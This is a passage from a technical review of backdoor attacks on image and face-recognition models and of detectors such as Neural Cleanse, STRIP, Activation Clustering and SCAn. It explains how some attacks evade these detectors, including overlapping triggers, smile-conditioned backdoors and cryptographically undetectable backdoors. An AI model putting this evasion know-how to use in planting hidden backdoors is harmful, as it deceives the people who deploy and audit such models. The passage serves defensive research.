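|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 2, polygons | 276 / 552 | 254 → 198 | 218 → 19 | 0.71 → 0.88 | 0.67 |
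| Round 2, filters | 276 / 552 | 260 → 204 | 293 → 32 | 0.63 → 0.87 | 0.67 |
| Round 3, polygons | 252 / 504 | 235 → 200 | 208 → 46 | 0.70 → 0.87 | 0.67 |
| Round 3, filters | 252 / 504 | 213 → 149 | 334 → 39 | 0.53 → 0.81 | 0.67 |
| Round 4, polygons | 143 / 504 | 137 → 105 | 355 → 53 | 0.44 → 0.86 | 0.78 |
| Round 4, filters | 361 / 504 | 331 → 242 | 376 → 46 | 0.53 → 0.81 | 0.58 |
| ImageNet, patches | 7 / 17 | 7 → 7 | 7 → 0 | 0.71 → 1.00 | 0.71 |

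On the round 2 polygon models, EX-RAY removed 199 false alarms but also 56 real detections, raising the share of backdoors missed from 8% to 28%. EX-RAY can only cancel alarms, so it can't recover any backdoor that ABS missed.

Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how common backdoors are. If one model in a hundred had a backdoor, about 2% of ABS's alarms would be genuine at these rates, compared with about 17% of EX-RAY's. A buyer using ABS would soon start ignoring its alarms. But a buyer with good reason to distrust a supplier might still prefer ABS despite the extra false alarms.

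The distinction also affects what a buyer can do about a flagged model. Liu and colleagues tried to repair five clean and five backdoored CIFAR-10 models by retraining them to ignore the recovered triggers. In the backdoored models, the smallest working trigger grew from 19 to 97 on average, and accuracy fell by one percentage point. In the clean models, it grew only from 25.8 to 60.2, and accuracy fell by almost three points. One natural trigger that resisted removal was between classes 3 and 5, which are cats and dogs in the usual CIFAR-10 numbering.

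Some of the missed backdoors follow from the method's central assumption. In one model, the planted trigger was a red polygon, and the two signs differed mainly in having red or white borders. The polygon's mask overlapped with this class difference, so EX-RAY mistook the planted backdoor for a natural one. EX-RAY also failed to reject a false alarm in a clean model whose two signs were so alike that almost any disturbance made the model confuse them. The disturbance that ABS found there did not resemble the difference between the signs.

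Faces offer an attacker more chances of this kind, because a backdoor's trigger can consist of people. Liu and colleagues describe a composite backdoor on YouTube Face, where the model classifies an image as a third person whenever it contains the features of two particular people. The trigger has no fixed pixels, and it still works when the two people look different from their training pictures. Neither ABS nor Neural Cleanse can detect it, because a size limit large enough to include this trigger also lets in too many natural ones.

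If the two people are A and B, and the model reports person C, then the trigger for a photograph of A is whatever identifies B. If B and C both have beards and A doesn't, the beard is part of both the trigger and the natural difference between A and C, so EX-RAY could well mistake the backdoor for a natural difference. If B has little in common with C, the overlap test can still work, even though the trigger consists entirely of class features. Class features in a trigger are therefore a risk to EX-RAY when the target, C, shares them.

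EX-RAY was tested on composite backdoors only on CIFAR-10, with 5 backdoored models and 20 clean ones. In Liu and colleagues' example, a car and an aeroplane together made the model answer "bird". ABS needed a large limit on trigger size to find these backdoors, and with that limit it flagged all 25 models. EX-RAY kept the 5 correct detections and cut the false alarms from 20 to 4. However, any two faces have far more in common than a car and a bird, so this result may not carry over to face recognition. *Complex Backdoor Detection by Symmetric Feature Differencing* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2022) later presented the same approach mainly as a way to find large and complicated triggers.

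An attacker who knows about EX-RAY can also deliberately make the trigger's features overlap with those of the target class. Liu and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 model so that triggered images produced activations like those of the target class. In the strongest version that still worked, the scanner detected the backdoor but also flagged 13 of 20 clean models, which makes its alarms nearly useless. The disguise also reduced the model's accuracy on clean images, from 0.89 in the weakest version to 0.82.

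### Why every detector needs an assumption

Khaddaj and colleagues argue that a trigger is just another feature of the data. If they are right, no refinement of the overlap test can remove the problem completely. In their comparison, two training sets have the same images and labels, including some cats in hats. An attacker added the hats to one set, while the cats in the other already wore hats when photographed. Identical training on these sets produces identical models, so a detector that examines only the data or the model must give the same answer for both sets and be wrong about one.

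Statisticians can find planted outliers when they know something about the rest of the data, for instance that it roughly follows a normal distribution. Khaddaj and colleagues point out that nobody has a comparable description of photographs. They support their claim with examples rather than a theorem about all possible detectors. Besides the hats, they cite the ABS developers' finding that antlers make CIFAR-10 models more likely to predict "deer", although nobody planted antlers as a trigger.

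EX-RAY is consistent with this limit because it relies on outside information. It uses the defender's own clean images to find how the two classes normally differ, and assumes that an attacker will have used something else. Antlers would count as natural because they distinguish deer from other animals. Hats would count as planted if the defender's pictures of cats contained none, even if photographers rather than an attacker had introduced them. The test therefore detects an unusual association but cannot establish who caused it.

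Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. Let $g_\phi(k)$ be the model's average output on images with feature $\phi$ when exactly $k$ training images have that feature. This output is higher when the model is more confident in the image's label. The strength of the feature is the gain from one more such image:

$$s_\phi(k) = g_\phi(k+1) - g_\phi(k).$$

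A successful backdoor must have high strength at some point, because the model has to start responding to the trigger within a fairly small number of images. If a natural feature were stronger, an attacker could use that instead, so there would be no reason for a defence to single out the planted one.

To estimate these strengths, they trained 100,000 small models on random halves of CIFAR-10 for each of eight attack settings. In one setting, a model trained on the poisoned data classified only 19.9% of triggered images correctly. Removing the most suspicious tenth of the training images and retraining raised this to 85.1%. In another setting, the assumption failed at first. Half of the training set contained so many triggered images that adding more made no difference, so the trigger's measured strength was close to zero. Using smaller subsets solved this. However, the method needs the training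 data.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) describes a separate limit that comes from cryptography rather than from resemblance to class features. A malicious trainer can plant a backdoor that only the holder of a secret key can use, in a model that looks just like an honestly trained one. For an input with $d$ values, the change that activates the backdoor has a size of about $d^{\varepsilon}$ for some small $\varepsilon$, while natural adversarial changes need about $\sqrt{d}$. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, $\sqrt{d}$ is about 388, and with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the backdoor change would be about 3, ignoring constants. So even when backdoor changes are far smaller than natural ones, a defender isn't guaranteed to find them.

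### The final report's verdict on trigger inversion

Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion "arguably the most successful approach" in the TrojAI competition, especially in the later phases, when the models grew larger. The main alternative, which looks for unusual statistics in a model's weights without running any images through it, was faster but worked less well on large networks. This is evidence against the idea that trigger inversion does particularly badly on large models, at least relative to the other methods.

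Performance is reported as AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 0.5. In round 2, the three teams using trigger inversion scored 0.91, 0.88 and 0.71. According to Liu and colleagues, ABS alone scored 0.74 on the hidden test models, and adding EX-RAY raised this to 0.89. But these teams could tune their detectors on hundreds of labelled models from the same round, which an agency with a single suspicious model would not have. Reese and colleagues also found that detectors easily overfitted to a round's peculiarities.

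Natural triggers remained a problem in the competition, but a limited one. Reese and colleagues took each team's best entry and counted the clean test models that at least half of the teams wrongly flagged. They found only 2 out of 72 in round 2, 11 out of 144 in round 3 and 6 out of 144 in round 4. Liu and colleagues found that up to 40% of the clean training models in round 2 had natural triggers that were hard to tell from planted ones, so the best entries must have avoided flagging most of these models.

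From round 3 on, the organisers used adversarial training, which exposes a model to deliberately altered images, to push similar classes apart and suppress natural triggers. ABS gave fewer false alarms in round 3. Yet in several rounds, the clean models that many teams mistook for backdoored ones tended to have received stronger adversarial training than the rest. Reese and colleagues treat this as a correlation that needs further study.

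They also searched directly for small patches that could change the outputs of round 11 models, which again classified road signs. In backdoored models, many of the most effective patches reproduced the planted trigger. Apart from these, no small patch on the sign worked more than 80% of the time, while the planted triggers almost always worked. They concluded that planted triggers were "effectively a different class of attack" and that natural triggers had not distorted the competition's results.

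The junco patch, at 78%, would fit this pattern. But the round 11 models had adversarial training, and ABS had found natural patches in earlier rounds that worked on every available image. Lookalike classes may produce natural triggers as reliable as planted ones, so an 80% cut-off would be risky for a model with thousands of faces. The report's executive summary is more cautious than its patch experiments would suggest, and describes natural triggers as blurring the distinction between a flawed model and an attacked one.

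Reese and colleagues list several limitations of trigger inversion. It assumes that the trigger is consistent and small in terms of the model's internal features, it can require a lot of computation, and it struggles when several triggers lead to the same class or when the trigger resembles ordinary data. They leave it to future research to develop a reliable way to tell natural vulnerabilities from planted triggers.

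## Sunglasses, hats and other objects worn on the face

Sunglasses and bandanas, unlike coloured polygons, do not look out of place on a face. In *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, Wenger, Passananti and colleagues (2020) photographed people wearing seven everyday objects, used the photographs to backdoor face classifiers, and tested four defences, all of which did badly. They suggest that a face model may already have internal features for such objects, so that photographs with and without the trigger produce similar activations. If they are right, this is early evidence that class features can hide a trigger. But their experiments do not rule out other explanations, including one unrelated to faces.

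### Seven objects on ten faces

Wenger and colleagues used 3,205 photographs of ten volunteers, taken indoors and outdoors and measuring 224 by 224 pixels. In 2,670 of them, the volunteers wore coloured dot stickers, sunglasses, an outlined or filled-in temporary tattoo, white tape, a bandana or clip-on earrings. In the other 535, they wore none of these. The researchers took three networks already trained on large face datasets (VGG16, ResNet50 and DenseNet), gave each a new final layer for the ten volunteers and retrained only the last two layers. In the main tests, a quarter of the training images were poisoned, meaning that they showed the object and were labelled with the target's name. Each volunteer served as the target in turn.

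Six of the objects worked well as triggers. Their attack success rates were 98% to 100% on VGG16, 95% to 100% on ResNet50 and 81% to 98% on DenseNet, with clean accuracy of at least 90%. Attacks using sunglasses or the bandana still succeeded more than 95% of the time in models that recognised up to 500 people. Earrings did much worse, with success rates of 69% on VGG16 and 58% on ResNet50. On DenseNet their success rate was 85%, but clean accuracy fell to 63%.

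Earrings are about as big as the tattoos, so size doesn't explain the difference. To test whether position did, Wenger and colleagues digitally moved the earrings to the middle of the face and the other two objects down to the neck, then retrained the models.

| Model | Object | Attack success, on face | Attack success, off face | Clean accuracy, on face | Clean accuracy, off face |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
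| VGG16 | Earrings | 99% | 69% | 100% | 91% |
| VGG16 | Bandana | 98% | 72% | 100% | 93% |
| VGG16 | Sunglasses | 99% | 81% | 100% | 90% |
| ResNet50 | Earrings | 98% | 58% | 85% | 88% |
| ResNet50 | Bandana | 99% | 88% | 100% | 66% |
| ResNet50 | Sunglasses | 100% | 73% | 100% | 78% |
| DenseNet | Earrings | 100% | 86% | 93% | 63% |
| DenseNet | Bandana | 98% | 95% | 94% | 64% |
| DenseNet | Sunglasses | 95% | 100% | 98% | 82% |

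Attack success was lower in eight of the nine comparisons when the object was worn off the face. Clean accuracy also fell in eight of the nine, and when the models misclassified ordinary photographs, they tended to assign them to the target. Wenger and colleagues think the models largely ignored an object at the edge of the picture and instead linked the target's name to facial features of the people in the poisoned photographs. If so, some of the off-face successes have little to do with the object. DenseNet, for example, might assign some people with a bandana round the neck to the target even without the bandana.

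Here class features interfere with how the model learns a trigger, which is a separate matter from whether a defender can find it. The result also seems inconsistent with Wang and colleagues' corner square, which succeeded 97% of the time despite being well away from the face. Perhaps a network with only two retrained layers can't easily learn to use a part of the picture that its earlier layers mostly ignore.

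### What three of the defences measure

Activation Clustering is a method for finding poisoned images in the training data. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) reason that a backdoored model can label a photograph "A" for two different reasons. A real photograph of A has A's features, while a poisoned photograph of B has B's features plus the trigger, so the two should produce different activations.

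The defender trains a model on the suspect data and takes the activations of its last hidden layer. For each label, the defender reduces the activations to fewer dimensions and splits them into two groups with k-means, an algorithm that looks for two centres with the points close around them.

K-means returns two groups even when the class is clean, so the defender needs a further test. One option is to compare their sizes, since Chen and colleagues found that clean classes split into roughly equal halves. Another is the silhouette score, which measures how distinct the groups are. If a point's average distance is $a$ to the rest of its own group and $b$ to the other group, its score is

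$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}.$$

Chen and colleagues suggest treating a class as poisoned if its average score exceeds a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15, and then discarding the smaller group. Both tests assume that poisoned images make up less than half of the class. A slower test that doesn't need this assumption is to retrain the model without the suspect group and check whether the new model still gives those images their stated label.

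K-means clustering separated more than 99% of the poisoned examples from the genuine ones on handwritten digits, small traffic signs and film reviews.

Spectral Signatures uses the same kind of data but looks for outliers. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, take the activations $R(x_i)$ of all images with one label, subtract their average $\bar R$, and find the direction $v$ along which they vary most. Each image then gets the score

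$$\tau_i = \big((R(x_i)-\bar R)\cdot v\big)^2.$$

If the defender expects a share $\varepsilon$ of the images to be poisoned, the method removes the $1.5\varepsilon$ with the highest scores and retrains the model. This works if the trigger causes the largest variation within the class. Tran and colleagues prove that the scores separate the two groups when

$$\lVert \mu_D-\mu_W\rVert^2 \;\ge\; \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}, \qquad \varepsilon<\tfrac12,$$

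where $\mu_D$ and $\mu_W$ are the average activations of clean and poisoned images and $\sigma^2$ limits how much either group varies in any direction. If 5% of a class is poisoned, the averages must lie about 11 standard deviations apart. The condition is sufficient rather than necessary, and Tran and colleagues did not try to find the best constant.

They tested the method on CIFAR-10 with triggers as small as one pixel. It removed many of the poisoned images, often all of them, but failed when they applied it to the pixels instead of the activations. The method remains in use. According to *SCRUB-FL* (2026), the method's core idea is that the trigger gives poisoned images a shared, consistent feature.

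STRIP checks live inputs, so it needs neither the training data nor the model's activations. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, blend the incoming picture with a series of other pictures and measure how much the model's answer varies. With $N$ blends $x_1,\dots,x_N$ and class probabilities $p_k$, the average entropy is

$$H = -\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_k p_k(x_n)\log_2 p_k(x_n).$$

The entropy is about 0.08 bits if the model gives one person 99% and another 1% for every blend, and 2 bits if it gives four people 25% each. Low entropy suggests a trigger, so the method works only if the trigger still works in the blended picture.

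A worn object could defeat all three methods. Photographs of one person already differ in lighting, pose and accessories, and sunglasses may change the image no more than these differences do. STRIP may fail simply because overlaying another face makes the object too faint.

### How the defences did

Wenger and colleagues ran the defences on models backdoored with each of the six effective objects. The table gives the share of models that Neural Cleanse flagged. For the other defences, it gives the share of poisoned images they found, averaged over the ten targets.

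| Object | Neural Cleanse | Activation Clustering | Spectral Signatures | STRIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dots | 60% | 43% | 44% | 34% |
| Sunglasses | 10% | 47% | 41% | 41% |
| Tattoo, outline | 0% | 54% | 43% | 11% |
| Tattoo, filled in | 0% | 48% | 44% | 21% |
| White tape | 30% | 41% | 41% | 39% |
| Bandana | 0% | 42% | 45% | 39% |

Activation Clustering also had a false positive rate of 58% to 74%, so it flagged clean photographs at a higher rate than poisoned ones. Removing the images that Spectral Signatures flagged and retraining lowered the attack success rate by less than 2%, which is unsurprising because more than half of the poisoned images remained. STRIP missed most triggered inputs at a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of clean ones.

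### Did the face hide the trigger?

The amount of poison is a simpler explanation for the results of the two methods that search training data. Four fifths of the 535 clean photographs went into training, or about 43 per person. Poisoning a quarter of the training set meant adding about 143 photographs labelled as the target. About 77% of the images with that label were therefore poisoned, but both methods assume that less than half are.

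These methods assume that poisoned images are a minority of their class, but here they were the majority. If k-means had separated the two groups perfectly, the smaller group would have contained the clean photographs. Spectral Signatures would have made the same mistake, because the class average lies close to the poisoned majority. If the two groups differed only along the main direction, the clean images would score about 11 times as high as the poisoned ones. Often picking the wrong group would explain Activation Clustering's high false positive rate, but Wenger and colleagues don't report what the groups contained.

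The Spectral Signatures results barely change from one object to another, which also suggests that the object mattered little. If Wenger and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ to the overall poisoning rate of 25%, the method would have removed 37.5% of each class. Removing the same share at random would have caught about 37.5% of the poisoned images, not much less than the 41% to 45% that the method found.

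Wenger and colleagues compared a VGG16's activations on clean photographs with its activations on photographs showing each object. The correlations were 0.60 to 0.86 in the last convolutional layer and 0.33 to 0.74 in the last fully connected layer. They argue that the features of clean images may already include real objects but do not include digital triggers. However, they give no correlations for a digital trigger, so it is hard to say whether those for real objects are unusually high.

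Clean and poisoned photographs can also be separable when their average activations are highly correlated. Suppose four units average 10, 8, 1 and 2 on clean photographs and 10, 8, 1 and 6 on poisoned ones. These invented averages have a correlation of 0.89, but the last unit separates the two groups perfectly if its activation on each photograph stays within 1 of the group's average.

Only the last two layers of VGG16 could be retrained, so its convolutional layers were the same before and after the attack. The figures for the last convolutional layer therefore describe how an ordinary face network responds to stickers and sunglasses, with or without a backdoor. According to the caption, the correlations come from a VGG16 with a sunglasses backdoor. If that was a single model, sunglasses were the only object in the comparison that worked as its trigger, and they had the lowest correlations,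 0.60 and 0.33.

The study shows that clean and poisoned activations have much in common, but it doesn't measure whether the trigger's effect overlaps with the features that identify people. Testing that would require running the defences on the same object in different positions, and Wenger and colleagues did not test them on earrings or on objects moved off the face. A coloured square in the middle of the face would have been another useful comparison, since it would cover facial features without resembling anything people wear.

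Comparing the six objects also gives little support to the overlap explanation. Sunglasses cover the eyes completely, yet STRIP detected them at least as often as any other object. It did worst on the tattoos, which fits Wenger and colleagues' explanation that physical triggers are harder to see after blending. Detection rates vary widely between targets, so small differences between objects are weak evidence.

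STRIP has similar trouble outside face recognition. *MISA* (2021) shows that for some backdoored traffic-sign and clothing classifiers, no entropy threshold separates triggered images from clean ones. A trigger in the main part of the picture could even produce higher entropy than a clean image, whereas STRIP relies on triggered images having lower entropy. Poor separation of activations isn't specific to faces either. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) gives an example on CIFAR-10 with a single-pixel trigger, which doesn't resemble a class feature.

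The general idea has better support in models that nobody has attacked. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* reports that Activation Clustering could not distinguish sets of clean images from sets that included images with natural triggers. Some of the clean sets had higher silhouette scores. So patterns that exploit what a model has already learned can evade this defence, and a clean class can split into two clear groups on its own.

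Sometimes the trigger is a facial feature. In *FaceHack*, Sarkar, Benkraouda and Maniatakos (2020) used smiles, raised eyebrows and ageing filters as triggers and reported that existing defences did not detect them. These triggers unavoidably overlap with the face, but they are also large, spread out and different on every face. Sarkar and colleagues chose those properties because many defences look for small, fixed patterns.

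### Traces outside the activations

A backdoor can produce similar activations and still be detectable by other means. In *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (October 2026), Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues measured the traces that ten backdoor attacks leave in the image, the activations, and the model's weights and channels (internal units that each produce one feature map). They studied 76 backdoored ResNet18 models, with further checks on a VGG16 and a small vision transformer.

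No attack left the smallest trace in the image, the activations and the parameters all at once. The attack that changed images least left fairly large traces inside the model, and the one with the smallest trace in the activations changed images more than most. Attack rankings based on image measures were almost unrelated to those based on activation measures, with an average correlation of −0.11. The correlation between image and parameter measures was −0.24. The uncertainty ranges for both correlations include zero.

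A backdoor can also leave a small trace because it works poorly. The model with the smallest trace in its activations had an attack success rate of only 41.6%. This explanation doesn't apply to the six worn objects, which were highly effective triggers.

Tajalli and colleagues found that images poisoned with WaNet, the backdoor that warps the whole picture, formed separate clumps according to their true class. A score designed for a single poisoned group can misjudge such data, so they propose a measure that compares each clump with the target class separately, dividing the combined spread of the two by the distance between their centres. In Wenger and colleagues' tests, the poisoned photographs of nine different people might well have formed nine clumps, leaving no single poisoned group for k-means to find. This would be a true case of source features obscuring a trigger, but nobody has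 checked it on these photographs.

Tajalli and colleagues used images of at most 80 by 80 pixels and didn't test faces or worn objects. They ran ten defences and found that each one's results depended mostly on the kind of trace it looks for. A defender who can't separate the activations may therefore do better by looking for the object itself.

### Searching for the object

Raj and colleagues take this approach by searching a collection of accessories. They released their paper in 2025 but call Wenger and colleagues' 2020 preprint recent, so the work probably dates from around 2020 or 2021. Their method begins with ordinary trigger inversion, looking for a pattern $v$ that makes the model classify clean faces as the target $t$:

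$$\min_v\; \mathbb{E}_x\big[\ell(t,f(x+v)) + \lambda_1\,\mathrm{TV}(v) + \lambda_2\lVert v\rVert_1\big].$$

The total variation term, TV, penalises differences between neighbouring pixels and so favours solid shapes over scattered dots. The resulting shape may not look like a real object, so the method compares it with pictures of 50 accessories, including sunglasses, hats, masks, bow ties and false moustaches, to find the position and size at which each fits best. It then pastes each accessory onto clean faces and ranks the accessories by how often the model returns the target.

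Raj and colleagues tested this on 50 face models, each with a different accessory as its trigger. The collection contained accessories similar to the triggers, but not the triggers themselves. The method placed an object of the right type and colour in its top five for 74% of the models, compared with 56% for a brute-force search that pasted every object at many positions and sizes. When they added 101 unrelated objects to the collection, the figures fell to 68% and 38%.

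Removing the total variation term makes the first step equivalent to Neural Cleanse's search, and the method still succeeded 66% of the time without it. So trigger inversion recovered useful information about worn objects on these face models, even when the pattern was unrecognisable. However, the accessories were added digitally to small images, and the search started from a known target class. When the trigger was a pair of objects, the method identified it in only 20% of cases, though the objects it proposed still fooled the models 89% of the time on average.

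Searching for a backdoor with objects similar to the trigger works only if those objects activate it, and Wenger and colleagues found that this varies. Most of 26 other accessories activated their bandana backdoors more than half the time, but only one of 15 other pairs of sunglasses ever activated their sunglasses backdoors. Three of the ten volunteers wore glasses in their ordinary photographs, so the models had apparently learned that glasses alone did not indicate the target. When Wenger and colleagues removed these three people and retrained, all 15 pairs activated the backdoor every time. How a few people in the dataset normally looked thus determined how precisely the model learned the trigger, and how easily a defender could find it with a similar object.

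### Asking vision-language models

Another option is to examine the photographs instead of the face model. In *From Detection to Correction*, Wahida, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025) showed each picture to five commercial models that can describe images, including versions of GPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. They asked the models about stickers, unnatural make-up, hidden watermarks and accessories that seemed digitally inserted. They treated a picture as poisoned if at least three of the five models flagged something suspicious.

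The test used 100 images from each dataset. The vote flagged all 10 poisoned images from PubFig and all 17 from Labeled Faces in the Wild, a collection of news photographs. It also wrongly flagged 5 of the 90 clean PubFig images and 1 of the 83 clean news photographs. Among the individual models, GPT-4.1 made no mistakes on either dataset, while Claude Sonnet 4 flagged almost half of the clean PubFig images and missed 3 of the 10 poisoned ones.

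Wahida and colleagues then altered the flagged images until a classifier trained only on clean images gave the right answer, and report that this always worked. But a defender with such a classifier could use it in place of the suspect one. The procedure also uses the true name of the person in the picture, and for a live photograph the system is supposed to produce that name.

This detector doesn't use the face model's activations, so it isn't affected if the trigger and class features share them. But it was tested on digitally added make-up and hidden patches. Wenger and colleagues' volunteers wore real sunglasses, so their photographs contain no digital insertion. With a stricter prompt, the detector could flag every pair of sunglasses, but it would also flag everyone who wears them for ordinary reasons.

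## Triggers that work only on certain people or with certain features

The sunglasses and bandanas that Wenger and colleagues tested worked as triggers on any face. In the third form of entanglement, an object works as a trigger only on faces with a certain feature, such as a smile, or only on a certain person's face.

Suppose that sunglasses make a model return "A", but only when the wearer is smiling:

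| | Smiling | Not smiling |
|---|---|---|
| Sunglasses | "A" | Correct name |
| No sunglasses | Correct name | Correct name |

For a source-specific backdoor, replace "smiling" with "is person B". An ordinary backdoor would give "A" in both cells of the top row.

### Why a search over all the images fails

Neural Cleanse looks for a small change that sends more than 99% of the clean images to one class. If the backdoor needs a smile as well as the planted sunglasses, and 40% of the defender's photographs show a smile, adding the sunglasses sends only about 40% of the photographs to A. If the backdoor works on only one person out of 64, adding the trigger sends fewer than 2%. The planted trigger therefore does not meet the 99% requirement, and the inequality $\delta_{\forall\to t} \le |T_t|$, on which Neural Cleanse relies, no longer holds.

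The search may instead return A's own features, or it may return the sunglasses with a painted smile, since that combination would work on everyone. If it returns the combination, the mouth in the recovered pattern is part of the real backdoor, and a defender would be wrong to dismiss it as a facial feature.

Tang and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse on 1,376 traffic-sign models with source-specific backdoors. It flagged the target class in 6.5% of them, but it also flagged 5.4% of the ordinary classes, so its alarms barely distinguished the two. In a separate experiment, they varied the share of all images on which a trigger worked, and the mask it computed for the target class became unusually small once that share reached about half. Neural Cleanse might therefore still detect a backdoor that depends on a very common feature, but it would not detect one that depends on a single person.

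Searching pair by pair avoids this problem, but the largest face dataset that Tang and colleagues used has 647,608 people, which makes about 419 billion ordered pairs. They argue that a divide-and-conquer approach can't reduce the number of searches, because Neural Cleanse rarely detects a source-specific trigger when it tests several source classes together.

Besides requiring a lot of computation, the pairwise search is unreliable even on small models. In *CASSOCK*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2022) found that it detected only 41% of source-specific backdoors on CIFAR-10 and 46% on traffic signs, although the defender already knew that any backdoor would be source-specific.

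Face recognition is also harder for the attacker. Wang, Gao and colleagues used a sixteen-layer face network to test a sunglasses backdoor meant to work on only one man. An ordinary source-specific backdoor worked on him only 48.7% of the time when it never misfired on other people. They suggest that opposite responses to the same sunglasses were hard for the model to learn. Their improved version reached 86.1%.

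### Splitting an activation into identity and variation

Tang and colleagues built a defence for this case, called SCAn (statistical contamination analyzer). Like Activation Clustering, it looks for two kinds of image under one label, but it first uses all the other classes to estimate how images within a class normally differ.

SCAn treats the activations $r$ of the network's second-to-last layer as a sum of two parts:

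$$r = \mu_t + \varepsilon.$$

The identity $\mu_t$ is the same in every photograph of person $t$. The variation $\varepsilon$ covers lighting, pose, expression and anything else that changes between photographs. SCAn assumes that this variation has the same distribution for everyone, so a smile shifts the activations in much the same way whoever is smiling. This lets SCAn pool photographs of many people, which helps when each person has only a few.

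The idea comes from face recognition, where a 2004 framework divided face images into differences between people, differences within one person's photographs, and noise. Tang and colleagues assume that a well-trained network removes most of the noise. To estimate the other two parts, they adapted a procedure from *Bayesian Face Revisited*, a 2012 paper. The procedure treats these parts, identity and variation, as normally distributed, with covariance matrices $S_\mu$ and $S_\varepsilon$. It starts with a guess at these matrices, estimates the two parts of each clean image, uses those estimates to update the matrices, and repeats.

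SCAn then asks whether the images with a given label fit one identity or two. It assigns them to two groups at random, estimates each group's identity, finds the direction that best separates the groups relative to $S_\varepsilon$, and reassigns the images. Once the groups settle, it computes

$$J_t=\sum_{r}\Big[(r-\mu_t)^{\top}S_\varepsilon^{-1}(r-\mu_t)-(r-\mu_{j})^{\top}S_\varepsilon^{-1}(r-\mu_{j})\Big],$$

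where $\mu_j$ is the identity of the group that contains $r$. A large $J_t$ means that two identities explain the images much better than one. SCAn compares this score across classes using the median absolute deviation, as Neural Cleanse does with mask sizes, but with a threshold of about 7.4 instead of 2.

A hypothetical layer with two units shows why $S_\varepsilon$ matters. The first unit responds to lighting. Across photographs of any one person, its standard deviation is 10 and the second unit's is 1. Half the images labelled "A" show B with the trigger, and they differ from the others by 4 in the second unit only. K-means would split the class into bright and dark photographs, because lighting causes most of the spread. SCAn uses $S_\varepsilon$ to divide each difference by the usual variation, so the gap in the second unit becomes four standard deviations, and each image adds about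 4 to $J_t$ on average.

### How well SCAn works

The table compares defences on traffic-sign models by their false positive rate at a 95% detection rate. The methods in the first three rows detect infected classes, and the rest detect triggered images. SentiNet, one of these defences, cuts out the part of an image that most affects the model's answer and pastes it onto other images to see whether they change class too.

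| Defence | Trigger works on every class | Trigger works on one source class |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 9.4% | 95.3% |
| Activation Clustering | 0% | 77.5% |
| SCAn, on training data | 0% | 0.15% |
| SentiNet | 0.08% | 82.6% |
| STRIP | 1.82% | 75.4% |
| SCAn, on live images | 0.20% | 0.32% |

Tang and colleagues also gave STRIP an unrealistic advantage by blending each image only with others from the backdoor's source class. STRIP's false positive rate was still 54.2%, apparently because blending two signs destroys some of the features that the backdoor depends on.

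SCAn uses more information than Neural Cleanse because it needs images that contain the trigger. The buyer of a finished model doesn't have these. The live version needs about 50 triggered images before it becomes reliable, which could mean 50 successful intrusions at a door with face recognition.

SCAn also needs clean images to estimate the normal variation, though a clean set 0.3% the size of the whole dataset was enough to find a single backdoor. It still worked when up to 17% of the supposedly clean images were contaminated. With a clean set 1% the size of the dataset, it began to miss infected classes once the model had eight or more backdoors.

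For the face test, Tang and colleagues trained a 101-layer network on MegaFace, which has about 4 million photographs of those 647,608 people at 128 by 128 pixels. With each of four triggers, the target's score was far above everyone else's. SCAn therefore worked even with a large network and a huge number of classes. It tests each class once instead of testing every pair.

The amount of poison may have made this test easy, though. The attack images made up 2% of the training set. If that means 2% of all the photographs, about 80,000 were labelled as one person, compared with an average of six per person. Counting the photographs under each name would have exposed that backdoor. Because $J_t$ is a sum over images, such a large class would also score highly even if its two groups were fairly close together. The traffic-sign test was less extreme, with 800 attack images added to a class that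 would normally have about 900.

Class features did raise some SCAn scores on MegaFace. People with both baby and adult photographs scored higher than other uninfected people, though well below the infected ones. When someone looks very different at two ages, their photographs resemble two identities under one label, which is the pattern SCAn is designed to detect. The gap between their scores and a real target's might shrink if far fewer images were poisoned.

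Wang, Gao and colleagues got weaker results with SCAn, which detected 64% of poisoned CIFAR-10 datasets and 61% of poisoned traffic-sign datasets, even though the backdoors were ordinary source-specific ones. They say they followed the original settings, so the difference is hard to explain. These are not face datasets, and their images are tiny, so faces and high resolution can't be responsible.

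### When the trigger includes ordinary features

SCAn assumes that a poisoned image has an identity of its own and that the variation around it is harmless. Two later attacks each undermine part of this assumption. CASSOCK is a source-specific backdoor whose trigger is laid over class features and resembles the target class's features. *Watch Out! Simple Horizontal Class Backdoor Can Trivially Evade Defense* (Ma, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) describes the horizontal class backdoor (HCB), which works on people of any class but needs an ordinary shared feature, such as a smile, alongside the trigger.

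CASSOCK's poisoned images already contain some of the target's identity features, so they are closer to the target's own images. Yang and colleagues propose a defence that suppresses the target's own features during its search, but this might also suppress part of CASSOCK's trigger.

SCAn has difficulty detecting HCB because, as Ma and colleagues point out, it learns an open mouth as part of everybody's normal variation and discounts it, even though the backdoor depends on it. The poisoned images also come from many different people, so they don't necessarily share a second identity. In Ma and colleagues' tests on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, SCAn missed 71.8% of the poisoned datasets.

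HCB also defeats the pairwise search, because no class in the table's top row is fully vulnerable. Even among photographs of B, the sunglasses work only on the smiling ones. A defender would have to guess that expression was the condition and then sort the images by it.

HCB is weak evidence that class features can hide a trigger, because a smile is hardly a class feature. CASSOCK is better evidence, but its tests against defences used small images of objects and traffic signs.

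### Removing the region that matters most

Doan, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe (2019), in *Februus*, take a different approach by cleaning every live image before the model classifies it. Their method first finds the regions that contribute most to the model's answer, using an existing tool called GradCAM. If $y^c$ is the score of the predicted class and $a_i$ is a feature map in the last convolutional layer, the heat map is

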